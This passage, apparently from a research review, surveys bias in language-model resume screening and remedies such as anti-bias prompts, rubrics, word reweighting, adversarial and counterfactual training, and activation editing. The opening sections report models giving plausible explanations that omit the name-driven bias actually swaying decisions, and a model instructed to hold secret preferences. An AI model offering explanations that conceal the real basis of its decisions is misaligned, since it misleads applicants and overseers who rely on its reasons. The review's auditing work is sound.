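Karvonen and Marks also tested whether a recruiter could detect prejudice by reading the model's written reasons. They examined a run in which Claude 4 Sonnet selected Black and female applicants for interviews at rates 10 to 11 percentage points higher than White and male applicants. For 63 resumes, changing the name and pronouns reversed the decision, but none of the explanations mentioned race or gender as a factor.

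In one pair, the model accepted Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker on the same resume. Both explanations included about 20 years of experience, a military background and a format that needed polish. In the explanation for Williams, the experience outweighed the format, while in the one for Baker, the format and the lack of modern technology experience kept him out of the top group. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who saw only that one.

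General instability may account for some of the 63 reversals, but it doesn't account for why one side had a clear advantage. Names must have influenced some of the decisions, but this influence did not appear in any of the explanations.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* reports a broader test with the same resumes and seven models that reasoned before answering. It counted a bias as unstated if no more than 30% of the explanations for changed decisions cited it. Five models had unstated preferences for women, and five had unstated preferences for applicants with signals of Black identity. Most of these preferences were 3 to 5 points. The models cited other factors more often. When the researchers varied applicants' proficiency in English, the interview rate changed by 21.5 points, and 79% of the explanations cited proficiency. Models may be more likely to cite a factor that sounds like a legitimate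 reason for a hiring decision.

Mentioning race in a response does not prove that race affected the decision. For one race-related signal, 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's ordinary responses mentioned race, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. Grok's responses about loans often added that the applicant's background was irrelevant. A search for demographic words would flag Grok far more often than GPT-4.1, but it would not show which model was more biased.

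The problem also occurs outside sensitive subjects. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports that models sometimes answered "yes" both when asked whether X is bigger than Y and when asked, in a separate session, whether Y is bigger than X. They gave a plausible argument each time.

Comparing a model's decisions detects bias better than reading its explanations. In another experiment from *Biases in the Blind Spot*, researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to secretly favour certain loan applicants. Their software found 34 of the 40 hidden preferences by changing one detail at a time and counting the decisions that changed. Explanations are still useful because an error in one, such as a misread date or an invented requirement, is evidence of a bad decision. But a good explanation is very weak evidence that the same applicant would have succeeded under another name.

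### Other instructions and newer models

Work published in 2026 gives mixed support for fairness instructions. *RupeeBias* (2026) tested recent models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GLM 5.1, on salary estimates for people in India. Adding a request for a fair and unbiased response usually reduced the differences between groups, but it increased them for some models. In Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, it increased them only for GLM 5.1. The result suggests that the inconsistency seen in 2025 models persists in newer ones, although the study tested salary estimates rather than screening. The neutrality instruction that Hoffstedde and colleagues tested in Japan made no clear difference.

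Gerszberg and colleagues found that an instruction to uphold the company's "values of diversity, equity, and inclusion" by evaluating everyone fairly did not consistently reduce bias. The wording is ambiguous, since a model could take the mention of diversity as a request to favour underrepresented applicants and the mention of fairness as a request not to. Their measure of bias also does not reliably show the size of an effect, because it is based on 1 − *p*, where *p* is the *p*-value of a test for a difference between groups. With thousands of answers per group, an instruction that removed most of the bias could appear to have done nothing.

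### Scoring against a rubric

Instead of telling the model what to ignore, an employer can specify what to assess. A rubric lists criteria, such as years of relevant experience or a required certificate, and describes what earns each score. The model scores the criteria separately, ideally pointing to a line of the resume each time, and ordinary software combines the scores with fixed weights:

total = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*s*ₖ

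Scoring each criterion separately and computing a weighted total removes the vague overall judgment of fit. It also makes a name-swap audit more informative, because the gap between groups in the total is the weighted sum of the gaps in the separate scores. The employer can see whether the bias comes from a criterion such as "communication" and then rewrite or drop it.

A model scoring with a rubric still sees the applicant's name. Averaging the separate scores tends to cancel out random errors, but not a consistent preference. If a model adds 0.1 points to women's scores on each of five equally weighted criteria, their average is also 0.1 points higher. Hoffstedde and colleagues' models gave a score for each criterion as well as an overall score, and still showed a preference for women.

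The model may also interpret the same evidence differently for different people. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) varied the attributes of freelancers' profiles to estimate how much weight a model gave to each. The model relied mainly on skills and experience, but the weights differed between demographic groups. Using software to combine the scores with fixed weights would prevent differences at that step, but the model could still score the same job history differently for different groups.

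Much of the research on rubrics concerns models that grade other models' answers, and it shows that a rubric's layout can affect the results. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that changing the order in which a rubric lists its possible scores changed the top-ranked candidate answer for 15% to 41% of prompts. Varying the order between runs and averaging the results can reduce this effect. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes similar effects from score labels and small changes in wording. It also reports that detailed rubrics helped with reasoning tasks but hurt with coding tasks when they introduced irrelevant criteria. An employer therefore needs to test a rubric like any other prompt, though these findings don't show that rubrics make hiring less fair.

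### When a local test is enough

A defender of anti-bias prompts could reasonably reply that an employer only needs an instruction that works with its own model, company text and adverts, and that it can check this with a name-swap audit before using the screener. Even in the experiment with Meta's details, Gemma-2 27B had a race gap of only 0.4 points with the instruction about hidden assumptions.

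A test result holds only as long as the test matches the use. With Meta's details and the legal reminder, GPT-4o had a race gap of just 1.3 points, and an employer might well have approved that combination. In the same run, however, it favoured women by 7.9 points. When Karvonen and Marks kept the reminder but asked for reasoning and added the top-10% rule, the race gap rose to 5.9 points and the sex gap to 13.1. An employer who tested only for race would have missed the sex gap, and one who became more selective after testing, when applications increased, would have missed the rise in both gaps.

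*Position* (2026), which argues for better standards in fairness evaluation, points out that the same model can pass or fail depending on the evaluator's choice of prompt, and that the safety filters around a model can also affect the result. The audit should therefore test the finished system with the same instructions, answer format and cutoff as real applications. It should also cover the markers that real applicants have, including colleges, clubs and ways of writing.

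The number of resumes matters as well. If *d* is the share of pairs in which the two versions get different decisions and *N* is the number of pairs, the smallest gap that a test has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 × √(*d* / *N*)

With *d* at 20%, a test with 200 pairs can easily miss a gap of 8 points, and detecting a gap of 2 points takes about 3,900 pairs. An employer who tries ten instructions and keeps the one with the smallest gap needs to retest it on new resumes, because its small gap may be due to chance.

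This is feasible for a large employer that fills the same kind of job all year with a fixed model version, and a good result is reasonable grounds for relying on the prompt until something changes. It is much harder for a recruitment agency whose clients each supply their own adverts and culture pages, since every new client changes the prompt. The agency could test a broad sample of clients' texts and treat the worst result as a warning, or it could stop allowing such text in the prompt. Meta's culture page contained almost no information about who could do the job, so leaving it out would remove little of use.

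## Tests of reweighting words and retraining the model

An employer who builds or retrains a screener can change how it scores resumes without editing the resumes or the prompt. This takes more work than changing the prompt, but it can reduce a detail's influence on the score without deleting the detail from the resume.

An early attempt to reduce bias in resume screening used no language model. In *Mitigating Demographic Bias in AI-based Resume Filtering*, Deshpande, Pan and Foulds (2020) described the problem as socio-linguistic bias. People from different countries tend to use different words in their resumes, so software that looks for words shared with the job advert may favour applicants from one country because of their wording alone.

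### Less weight for group-linked words

Deshpande and colleagues worked with tf-idf, a matching method much older than language models. It gives each word *t* in a document the weight

tf-idf(*t*) = tf(*t*) × log(*N* / *n*)

where tf(*t*) is how often the word appears in that document, *N* is the number of documents, and *n* is the number that contain the word. Words that appear almost everywhere, such as "and", get almost no weight, while rare words get a lot. The screener ranks resumes by the cosine similarity between their weights and the advert's. But a word can be rare because only one group uses it, and tf-idf then gives it a high weight even if it has nothing to do with the job.

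The researchers used 135 resumes from people applying for accounting and finance jobs in Singapore, 45 each from applicants of Chinese, Indian and Malaysian origin, and nine job adverts, three from each country. Of the resumes that tf-idf selected, 47% came from the Malaysian group, 42% from the Indian group and 11% from the Chinese group.

To correct this, they calculated a ratio for every word:

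p-ratio(*t*) = lowest share of any group's resumes containing *t* / highest share of any group's resumes containing *t*

A word that all groups use equally often has a p-ratio of 1, and a word that one group never uses has a p-ratio of 0. Multiplying the weights directly by this ratio gave words like "and" too much influence again, so the preferred version passes the ratio through an S-shaped curve:

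new weight(*t*) = tf-idf(*t*) × σ(λ × (p-ratio(*t*) − τ)), with σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The cutoff τ determines how uneven a word's use can be before it loses weight, and λ determines how sharply the weight then falls. The counts below are invented, but they give p-ratios close to those a later experiment found for the same two words.

| | "finance" | "Shanghai" |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese group's resumes with the word | 30 of 45 | 21 of 45 |
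| Indian group's resumes with the word | 27 of 45 | 3 of 45 |
| Malaysian group's resumes with the word | 30 of 45 | 3 of 45 |
| log(*N* / *n*) | 0.44 | 1.61 |
| p-ratio | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Multiplier with λ = 50 and τ = 0.6 | almost 1 | almost 0 |

Suppose an advert contains "finance" and "Shanghai" once each. Of these two words, one applicant's resume contains only "finance" and another's only "Shanghai". If we ignore all other words, tf-idf gives the first resume a similarity to the advert of 0.26 and the second 0.96. With the new weights, the first has a similarity of almost 1 and the second almost 0.

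With these values of λ and τ, the Chinese group's share of the selected resumes rose from 11% to 27%. The groups were the same size, so the ratio between the lowest and highest selection rates can be calculated from the shares. It rose from 0.24 to 0.63, which still fails the four-fifths rule. The paper gives overall ratios of 0.07 and 0.92, but these don't follow from the shares it reports. The method also made selection less even for some adverts. For those from China, the published ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.50.

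It is uncertain how much accuracy the new method loses. According to three annotators, 90% of the resumes that tf-idf selected suited the job, compared with 87% for the new method. However, the researchers measured accuracy with the cutoff τ at 0.32 and fairness with τ at 0.6. The difference could be important for a word like "audit", which had a p-ratio of 0.57 in the later experiment. Auditing is obviously relevant to an accounting job, but the word would lose nearly 80% of its weight at the higher cutoff and almost none at the lower one.

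Small samples can also cause useful qualifications to be discounted. Suppose that 5% of applicants in every group hold a certain certificate. With 45 resumes per group, there is a 27% chance that at least one group's sample won't contain it. The certificate's p-ratio would then be zero, and it would count for almost nothing. Words such as "Mandarin" would lose weight even for jobs that require the language, and the accuracy figures couldn't reveal this because the annotators disregarded language requirements.

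The researchers also selected only resumes whose origin was clear from the applicant's education or early employment, so place names were unusually good clues. After the adjustment, "China" and "Kong" dropped out of the Chinese group's ten most heavily weighted words, and "credit" entered. The change is sensible but concerns where people have lived more than how they write.

Adjusting word weights has an advantage over quotas, which the team also tested. Taking an equal share of resumes from each group made the ratio exactly 1, but accuracy fell to 77%, and an employer would need to know every applicant's origin. With adjusted weights, the employer needs to know origin only for the resumes used to calculate the weights.

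### From word counts to whole texts

Li, Li and Lu (2023), in *National Origin Discrimination in Deep-Learning-Powered Automated Resume Screening*, applied the same idea to word embeddings, which represent each word by a fixed list of numbers. They multiplied each word's list by its fairness weight, and their screener then added up the lists for all the words in a resume. They tested this with 105 resumes and nine adverts, again from China, India and Malaysia. With one common set of embeddings and the S-shaped weights, the overall ratio of selection rates rose from 0.31 to 0.78, and the share of selected resumes that suited the job rose from 62% to 69%.

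For the adverts from India, however, the ratio was 0.17 before and 0.19 after. An overall ratio can look much better than the ratios for individual adverts, because adverts that favour one group offset adverts that favour another, but applicants are still affected by the bias in the particular advert they apply to.

Neither version works directly with a model that processes whole texts. Word2vec, the source of Li and colleagues' embeddings, gives "Shanghai" the same numbers in every resume, so those numbers can be multiplied by a weight. In a Transformer, such as BERT or the GPT models, the numbers for each word also depend on the words around it. Reducing the numbers for "Shanghai" would leave traces of the word in the numbers for nearby words. Deleting the word instead would be redaction, which can leave other clues to the applicant's origin.

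Word counts also don't capture grammar. "I be closing the store" and "I will be closing the store" both contain "be". Every group uses that word, so its p-ratio is close to 1 and its weight stays the same. A Transformer can distinguish the two sentences, so its output can still depend on the dialect.

### Hiding gender during training

Training can act on information spread across many words. This is most needed when a screener learns from an employer's past ratings, because it also learns any prejudice in them. Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, simulated this with 24,000 synthetic profiles. Each had a short biography and seven ratings of qualities such as education, experience and language skills. Each profile also had a fair score, calculated from the ratings and the occupational sector, and a biased score that disadvantaged women.

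The researchers left two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, unchanged and trained a small scoring network on their output. The network never received the candidate's gender as a separate input, but when it learned from the biased scores, it picked up gender from the biographies. They tested two remedies:

- Masking. A technique called integrated gradients estimates how much each word contributed to a score. The researchers used it to find influential words that revealed gender, such as "husband", then masked them along with the names and trained the network again.
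- Adversarial training. A second network tries to guess gender from the numbers that the scoring network computes partway through. The scoring network learns to predict scores while making these guesses fail.

In outline, adversarial training minimises

error in the score − λ × error in the gender guess

Here λ sets the weight of hiding gender relative to matching the scores. The second network keeps learning too, so hiding gender gets harder as training goes on.

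The table covers each screener's shortlist, which is the 500 candidates it ranked highest. "Best candidates found" is the share of the 500 candidates with the highest fair scores who made the shortlist.

| Training | Women, BERT | Best candidates found, BERT | Women, RoBERTa | Best candidates found, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair scores | 51.4% | 78.2% | 52.2% | 75.2% |
| Biased scores | 30.6% | 71.2% | 33.0% | 69.8% |
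| Biased scores, words masked | 49.2% | 75.4% | 51.0% | 73.0% |
| Biased scores, adversarial training | 45.8% | 83.0% | 45.4% | 80.0% |

Both remedies removed most of the bias and found more of the best candidates than ordinary training on the biased scores. Adversarial training left men slightly ahead, but it found more of the best candidates than training on the fair scores. That advantage may be specific to this data. The fair scores depend only on the seven ratings and the sector, so most of each biography is noise, and the penalty may have made the network rely less on that noise.

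Adversarial training did not remove gender completely. When Peña and colleagues plotted the network's internal numbers, men and women still formed separate groups within each sector. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, had found the same problem in several other text tasks. By the end of training, the guessing network did no better than chance, but a new classifier trained on the same internal numbers did substantially better. The guessing network's failure may therefore only show that this particular network cannot detect the attribute. In *Closing the Gender Wage Gap* (2022), an experiment on job recommendation, a classifier identified gender from resumes with 86% accuracy before any treatment, 85% after word substitution and 82% after adversarial training.

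A screening model whose internal numbers can be used to infer gender may still treat men and women alike if its final score doesn't depend on that information. But the information is still in the network, so the old preference could return if the employer later retrains the last part on new biased ratings.

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, tested whether adversarial training could replace the removal of gendered words. They used the same profiles with nine embedding models, from older word embeddings to two from OpenAI. A classifier identified gender with at least 97% accuracy from the original profiles, and with 75% to 80% accuracy after names, pronouns and titles were removed from the biographies. They then trained screeners on the biased scores and examined the top 100 candidates. The figures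 below are averages over the nine models and come from their published results. The first column of figures gives the number of candidates from the less represented sex divided by the number from the other.

| Biographies and training | Ratio in top 100 | Best candidates found | Gap between men and women found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary training | 0.28 | 67% | 54 points |
| Original, adversarial training | 0.55 | 76% | 31 points |
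| Gendered words removed, ordinary training | 0.75 | 74% | 16 points |
| Gendered words removed, adversarial training | 0.76 | 78% | 19 points |

Removing the words improved fairness much more than adversarial training did. Doing both found more of the best candidates but hardly changed the average ratio. The ratio improved for five models, worsened for three and stayed the same for one. With OpenAI's smaller model, it fell from 0.92 to 0.67. An employer therefore can't assume that adding a second remedy will make screening fairer.

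Adversarial training looks much weaker here than in the experiment by Peña and colleagues. With BERT, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys got a ratio of 0.35 on the original biographies, while Peña and colleagues got 0.85. The two teams built and tuned their networks differently. A shortlist of 100 is also a harder test than one of 500, because a slight advantage in average score matters most at the top of the ranking. The result for the shorter list is therefore more relevant to an employer with five interviews to offer.

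The task in both experiments was also simpler than it would be with real records. The bias in the scores depended directly on gender, so hiding gender removed its cause. If past recruiters marked down everyone with a career break, a screener could learn that rule without any information about gender, and the rule might still hurt women more than men.

### Training on pairs of dialects

Counterfactual fine-tuning trains the model to score both versions of a text alike, without trying to hide the group. Kondapally and colleagues tried it with their pairs of tweets. They first had Llama-3.1-8B rate each Standard American English tweet alone on the twelve traits, then trained it to give those same ratings to both versions. The training adjusted a small set of added weights, used about 1,400 pairs and took about an hour. They kept 173 pairs for testing.

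When the trained model rated tweets one at a time, the standardised gap between dialects shrank for about half the traits, including laziness, unsophistication and incoherence. It grew for others, such as aggression and rudeness. The paper's introduction lists intelligence, articulation and sophistication as improved, but its results section lists them as worse.

The side-by-side results were weaker. The gap shrank for four traits (determination, sophistication, rudeness and aggression) and grew for the other eight. Before training, Llama's average side-by-side ratings differed most on unsophistication (2.03 for Standard American English and 3.29 for African American English) and incoherence (1.93 and 3.14). The standardised gap grew on both. The paper charts the changes in Cohen's *d* but does not tabulate the values before and after training, so the overall size of the effect is hard to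 judge.

One likely reason for the difference is that the model was trained only to rate single tweets, not to compare two. An employer who fine-tunes a screener to score resumes individually and then uses it to choose between finalists could run into the same problem.

Refusals complicate the comparison further. When given each tweet alone, Llama refused to rate 42% of the African American English tweets and 39% of the others before training, and 5.5% and 2.9% after it. Kondapally and colleagues excluded refusals from the analysis, so the figures before and after training cover partly different tweets. Some of the change in the gaps may come from tweets that the original model refused to rate.

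The team also tried telling the model that different dialects can express the same meaning and that dialect should not influence its ratings. They report that this instruction reduced bias in the side-by-side setting and for several traits in single ratings, and that it sometimes worked better than fine-tuning. They still prefer fine-tuning because the results of prompting varied more with the wording and from run to run. In the caption to their chart, however, they describe the effects of prompting as small and mixed, with side-by-side gaps that often remained. On this evidence, neither method is clearly better, and an employer could reasonably test the instruction first because it costs almost nothing.

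### Which score to copy

Fine-tuning on pairs requires choosing a shared score. Suppose a model gives the Standard American English version of an answer 4 out of 5 and the African American English version 2. Training could close the gap by moving both scores to 4, to 2, or to their average of 3. The choice affects other applicants, because someone with a score of 3.5 would rank below both versions if the target is 4 and above both if it is 3.

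Kondapally and colleagues chose the Standard American English score as the target because the original model rated those tweets less negatively. They say they don't mean to treat Standard American English as a norm. The choice is reasonable if the model scores standard English fairly and underrates the other dialect. If the model instead overrates standard English for sounding educated, the training extends the inflated score to both versions, and equally good answers that have no rewritten version in the training data may not benefit. Any extra polish in the annotators' translations would also raise the target.

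The more basic problem is that the fine-tuning target comes from the model itself. If the model overrates confident but empty answers in standard English, fine-tuning makes it overrate them in African American English too. Equal scores for paired texts improve discriminant validity, but they are not evidence that the screener picks better applicants. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys make a similar point about their accuracy measure, which compares predictions with the biased scores. A fairer screener should match those scores less closely, so a higher error can be a good sign.

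An employer could ask experienced staff to rate the content of the answers and use their ratings as the target for both versions. This would cost more, and the raters might share the model's prejudice, so the employer could show them only the standard version or a plain summary of the facts. The employer could instead penalise any difference between the two scores without specifying what either should be. This would also require some other measure of quality, because a model can avoid the penalty by giving everyone the same score.

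Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models at Work*, used a different target. They trained a model to rewrite job adverts, rewarding it when a separate matching engine returned a more diverse set of candidates, and tested it on a public dataset and a real hiring platform. This helps an employer who can't retrain the matching engine. But more diverse matches don't necessarily mean that equally qualified people are treated equally, and a rewrite could increase diversity by making the advert vaguer about what the job requires. The employer would need to check that the new matches are still qualified.

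### Training on one marker and testing on others

None of the hiring experiments described here trained a screener on one marker and then tested it on another. The closest evidence comes from *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026), which trained three small models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) to avoid gender stereotypes and then tested them on other attributes. It used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In one example, parents must choose between a male and a female preschool teacher, and the question asks which teacher is bad. If the text gives no relevant information, the correct answer is that nobody can tell. Another version mentions the female teacher's poor reviews, so she is the correct answer.

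Training on 3,847 questions about gender raised overall accuracy for every attribute, including race, age and religion, in all three models. But on questions without enough information to answer, all three models became significantly less accurate about physical appearance, and Llama also became less accurate about sexual orientation and disability.

The gains were largest on questions whose text contained the answer. This suggests that training may have made the models more willing to name a person, which is a mistake when the text doesn't give enough evidence to choose. In hiring, the equivalent mistake would be to rank one of two equally qualified applicants above the other. Some of the improvement may also have had little to do with fairness, because the training and test questions had similar formats and Mistral gave many more answers in the required form after training.

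Reducing one bias may or may not reduce another. A name signals both gender and ethnicity, so hiding it can reduce two biases at once. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), a survey, describes a method that makes a model's representation of a person less informative about their name, and reports that this made both gender and ethnicity harder to infer in a job classification task. A name and a dialect may both suggest that an applicant is Black, but they have no words in common, so training a model to ignore "Lakisha" may not teach it to ignore the habitual *be*. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) disabled parts of a model without retraining it and found that some changes that reduced gender bias increased race bias.

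An employer who fine-tunes a screener on names should therefore repeat the audit for dialect, clubs, schools and languages, using both individual scores and side-by-side choices. Kondapally and colleagues trained their model in about an hour, so preparing fair pairs for each marker would be most of the work.

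## Tests of editing the model's internal representations

Editing activations changes the numbers a model computes as it reads a resume, but not the model's weights. Its main attraction is that one edit might work on several markers. If a model represents a name, a college and a club all as signs that an applicant is Black, neutralising that shared representation would address all three at once.

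### Finding a demographic direction

A *demographic direction* is a direction in activation space along which a model separates two groups. Researchers usually find one by running the model on many texts that suggest one group and many that suggest the other, averaging the activations for each group, and subtracting one average from the other.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the average activation is (1.8, 2.4) for texts with White-associated names and (0.6, 0.8) for texts with Black-associated names. The difference is (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2. Dividing the difference by its length gives the direction *u* = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1.

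The *projection* of an activation onto this direction measures how far along it the activation lies. It is the sum of the products of the activation's numbers and the direction's matching numbers. The projection of the White-associated average is 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 2.4 = 3, and that of the Black-associated average is 1. An activation of (4, 2) has a projection of 4, so it lies further to the White-associated side than that group's average.

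Researchers can then add the direction to the activation, remove the activation's projection onto that direction, or move the projection to the midpoint between the two groups, which is 2 here.

| Operation | (4, 2) becomes | New projection | Group averages afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2 × *u* | (5.2, 3.6) | 6 | 5 and 3 |
| Delete the projection | (1.6, −1.2) | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Move to the midpoint | (2.8, 0.4) | 2 | 2 and 2 |

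Adding the same amount to every activation leaves the groups as far apart as before, so it is mainly useful for testing whether a direction affects decisions. Deletion and moving to the midpoint both remove the difference. Deletion is riskier because it sets activations along the direction to zero, which may be far from the values the model normally computes. If the group averages were 103 and 101, deletion would change every activation greatly, while moving to the midpoint would change most only slightly. In early trials by Karvonen and Marks, deletion worked for Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but left the Gemma-3 models, which have unusually large activations, unable to give valid answers.

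### From repeated projection to LEACE

The idea of removing a group from a model's numbers is older than chat models. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection. They trained a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results, to predict gender from word embeddings. They deleted the direction it relied on, trained a new classifier on what remained, and repeated the process. (The nullspace is the set of directions that a classifier ignores.)

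After 35 rounds of removing learned directions, a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying gender had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten directions learned from data lowered it to 54.4%, while removing ten chosen by hand from word pairs such as "she" and "he" lowered it only to 80.7%. But a small neural network, which can also detect nonlinear patterns, still identified gender 85% of the time after all 35 rounds. More recent methods try to remove these nonlinear traces too. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports doing so on biographies while keeping roughly 13 to 18 percentage points more accuracy at predicting profession than competing methods.

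Ravfogel and colleagues also tried their method on tweets in African American English and Standard American English. A classifier had to label each tweet as happy or sad. In the most unbalanced data, 80% of the happy tweets were in African American English and 80% of the sad ones were in Standard American English. The edit reduced the gap between dialects in how often the classifier identified a given label correctly, from 0.45 to 0.15, but overall accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Guessing the label from dialect alone would be right 80% of the time, so some of the lost accuracy had probably come from relying on dialect.

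*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that deleting the single direction between the average embeddings of the two gender groups hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of deletion did, and changed the rest of the embeddings less.

*LEACE* (2023) contains a proof of why this works. A linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess if, and only if, the groups have the same average. The reason is that a linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average, so equal averages leave it nothing to separate them by. The paper also derives the smallest edit that makes the averages equal:

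*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the average over everyone. *W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, a step called whitening. *P* picks out the part that separates the groups, and *W*⁺ reverses the rescaling. When the groups are the same size, *μ* is halfway between their averages, so the edit moves both averages to that midpoint.

### The edit for resumes

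*Affine concept editing* applies the midpoint operation inside a language model while it runs. Karvonen and Marks took their directions from the short synthetic questions by Tamkin and colleagues about loans, jobs and other decisions, and then tested them on real resumes. For race and gender separately, and at every layer, they:

1. averaged the activations over all tokens for each group, giving *r*₊ and *r*₋;
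2. divided the difference by the standard deviation *σ* of each number in the activation, *d* = (*r*₊ − *r*₋) / (*σ* + 0.0001), and rescaled the result to length 1, *u* = *d* / ‖*d*‖;
3. found the midpoint of the two projections, *b* = ½(⟨*r*₊, *u*⟩ + ⟨*r*₋, *u*⟩), where ⟨*r*, *u*⟩ means the projection of *r* onto *u*;
4. replaced every activation *v* with *v*′ = *v* − Σ(⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*, where the sum covers the race and gender directions.

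For a single direction *u* = (0.6, 0.8) with *b* = 2, the activation (4, 2) becomes (4, 2) − (4 − 2) × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.8, 0.4), as in the table.

The scaling in the second step prevents a few highly variable numbers from dominating the direction, and it reduced the loss of general ability in the Gemma-3 models. But it weakens the edit. Suppose the second number in the example varies twice as much as the first. The scaled difference is then (1.2, 0.8), and an edit along that direction reduces the distance between the group averages from 2 to about 0.67, not to zero. LEACE avoids this problem by reversing its rescaling after the projection, which the published formulas for the resume edit don't do. The proof that linear classifiers can't detect the group after editing therefore doesn't apply to this edit, and only experiments can show how well it works.

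### Results on four open models

In the experiment with Meta's location and culture page, the four open models had favoured Black applicants despite anti-bias instructions, and Mistral's gap averaged more than 11 points. With the edit, the gaps were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit was similarly effective with General Motors' details and the rule to accept only the top 10%, and it removed most of the advantage for women. The prompts still contained the anti-bias instructions, so these results reflect the edit and the instructions combined.

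The college test is more informative about transfer. When Karvonen and Marks added alumni networks to resumes without names, gaps reached 7.6 points. The same edit reduced these to below 2.5 points, although its directions came from questions that signalled race through names and explicit statements, not colleges. Of the hiring experiments described so far, this is the best evidence that a fix built from one marker can work on another. However, the test covers four colleges and one added line per resume, and the directions could also encode another difference between the colleges, such as prestige.

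The researchers checked for side effects by measuring the average share of applicants the model accepted and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic and professional subjects.

| Model | MMLU score, before and after | Accepted, plain prompt | Accepted, Meta's details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 86.9% → 85.5% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 95.2% → 94.9% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
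| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 92.8% → 94.6% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 85.6% → 84.9% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

The edit lowered MMLU scores by 0.1 to 3.7 points. With the plain prompt, where there was little bias to remove, acceptance rates moved by at most 1.8 points. With Meta's details, they moved by up to 13.5 points, which Karvonen and Marks attribute mainly to the correction of bias. That can't fully explain the change in Gemma-3 12B. Its race gap had averaged about 10 points, so it had accepted roughly 48% of White applicants and 59% of Black applicants. After the edit, it accepted 67% overall, more than either group's earlier rate. An employer who used this edit would have to reset the cutoff. The MMLU score is also little evidence of whether the edited model can still recognise the better of two applicants.

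### An earlier edit that transferred poorly

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, got more modest results with two much smaller models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They created short profiles of university and job applicants, with names that suggested the applicant was Asian, Black, Latino or White. A job applicant's profile contained little besides the name, years of experience, highest degree and number of referrals.

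Nguyen and Tan found a subspace, a set of many directions, by training with distributed alignment search instead of subtracting averages. The method copies the part of the activation that lies in the subspace from one prompt to another with a different name, and adjusts the subspace until the model answers as if the name had changed too. The best subspace for Gemma had 500 of 2,048 dimensions. To remove bias, they replaced each applicant's values in this subspace with the average across races, at one layer and only for the last token of the prompt.

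The *BiasScore* measures how much a model's decisions vary with race. For each set of qualifications, the model makes four decisions (1 for yes, 0 for no), one for each race. The score is the standard deviation of those four decisions, averaged over all sets of qualifications and multiplied by 100. It is 0 if race never changes a decision and 50 if every set gets two acceptances and two rejections. Gemma's original score for university admissions was 13.5, so race changed at least one of the four decisions for roughly three in ten sets. The edit reduced Gemma's score by 57% for admissions and 38% for hiring. It reduced Llama's score by 32% for admissions but did not work for hiring.

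Nguyen and Tan then took a subspace learned from Gemma's admissions decisions and tried it in three new settings. They compared editing it with cruder edits, such as deleting 500 random dimensions or replacing the layer's whole activation with an average. The last column gives the lowest score from either control.

| New setting | BiasScore before | After the edit | Change in share accepted | Best crude edit |
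|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring instead of admissions | 7.3 | 2.7 | +4 points | 4.0 |
| Profile as a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | −37 points | 6.5 |
| Race stated in the profile | 22.3 | 4.8 | +21 points | 5.1 |

Deleting random dimensions achieved most of the reduction in bias seen when the edit was moved from admissions to hiring, so that reduction is weak evidence that the edit transfers. When resumes were formatted as a bulleted list, the edited model accepted only about 4% of applicants. This left few decisions for race to change, so the lower bias score is misleading. Reformatting resumes could therefore make a screener useless even if the edit worked in the original format.

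### Why the two results differ

Part of the contrast comes from the measures. The BiasScore counts every profile for which the model's answer changes with race, while Karvonen and Marks report the difference between two groups' acceptance rates, in which opposite errors cancel. By the second measure, the hiring edit by Nguyen and Tan looks much better, since it changed the gap between White and Black applicants from 7.5 points to −1.5. The admissions edit looks worse in one respect, because it turned a 12-point advantage for White applicants into a 5-point advantage for Black applicants.

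The collapse with bulleted lists more likely comes from how the subspace was learned, since the measures don't explain it. The training rewards any set of directions that changes the answer correctly, and by the last token the model has probably begun to combine the name with the qualifications. Some of the 500 dimensions may therefore represent a leaning towards yes or no in that format. Averages over all tokens, from questions on many subjects, should depend less on any one format. Karvonen and Marks also edited every layer, which makes it harder for later layers to recover race from the name.

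Their models were also four to thirteen times larger, and larger models may represent race more consistently. Neither team tried its method on the other's models or prompts. One could find out which difference matters by running both edits on the same model and resumes, then changing the number of directions, the edited layers and the source texts one at a time.

### Deleting directions can worsen other biases

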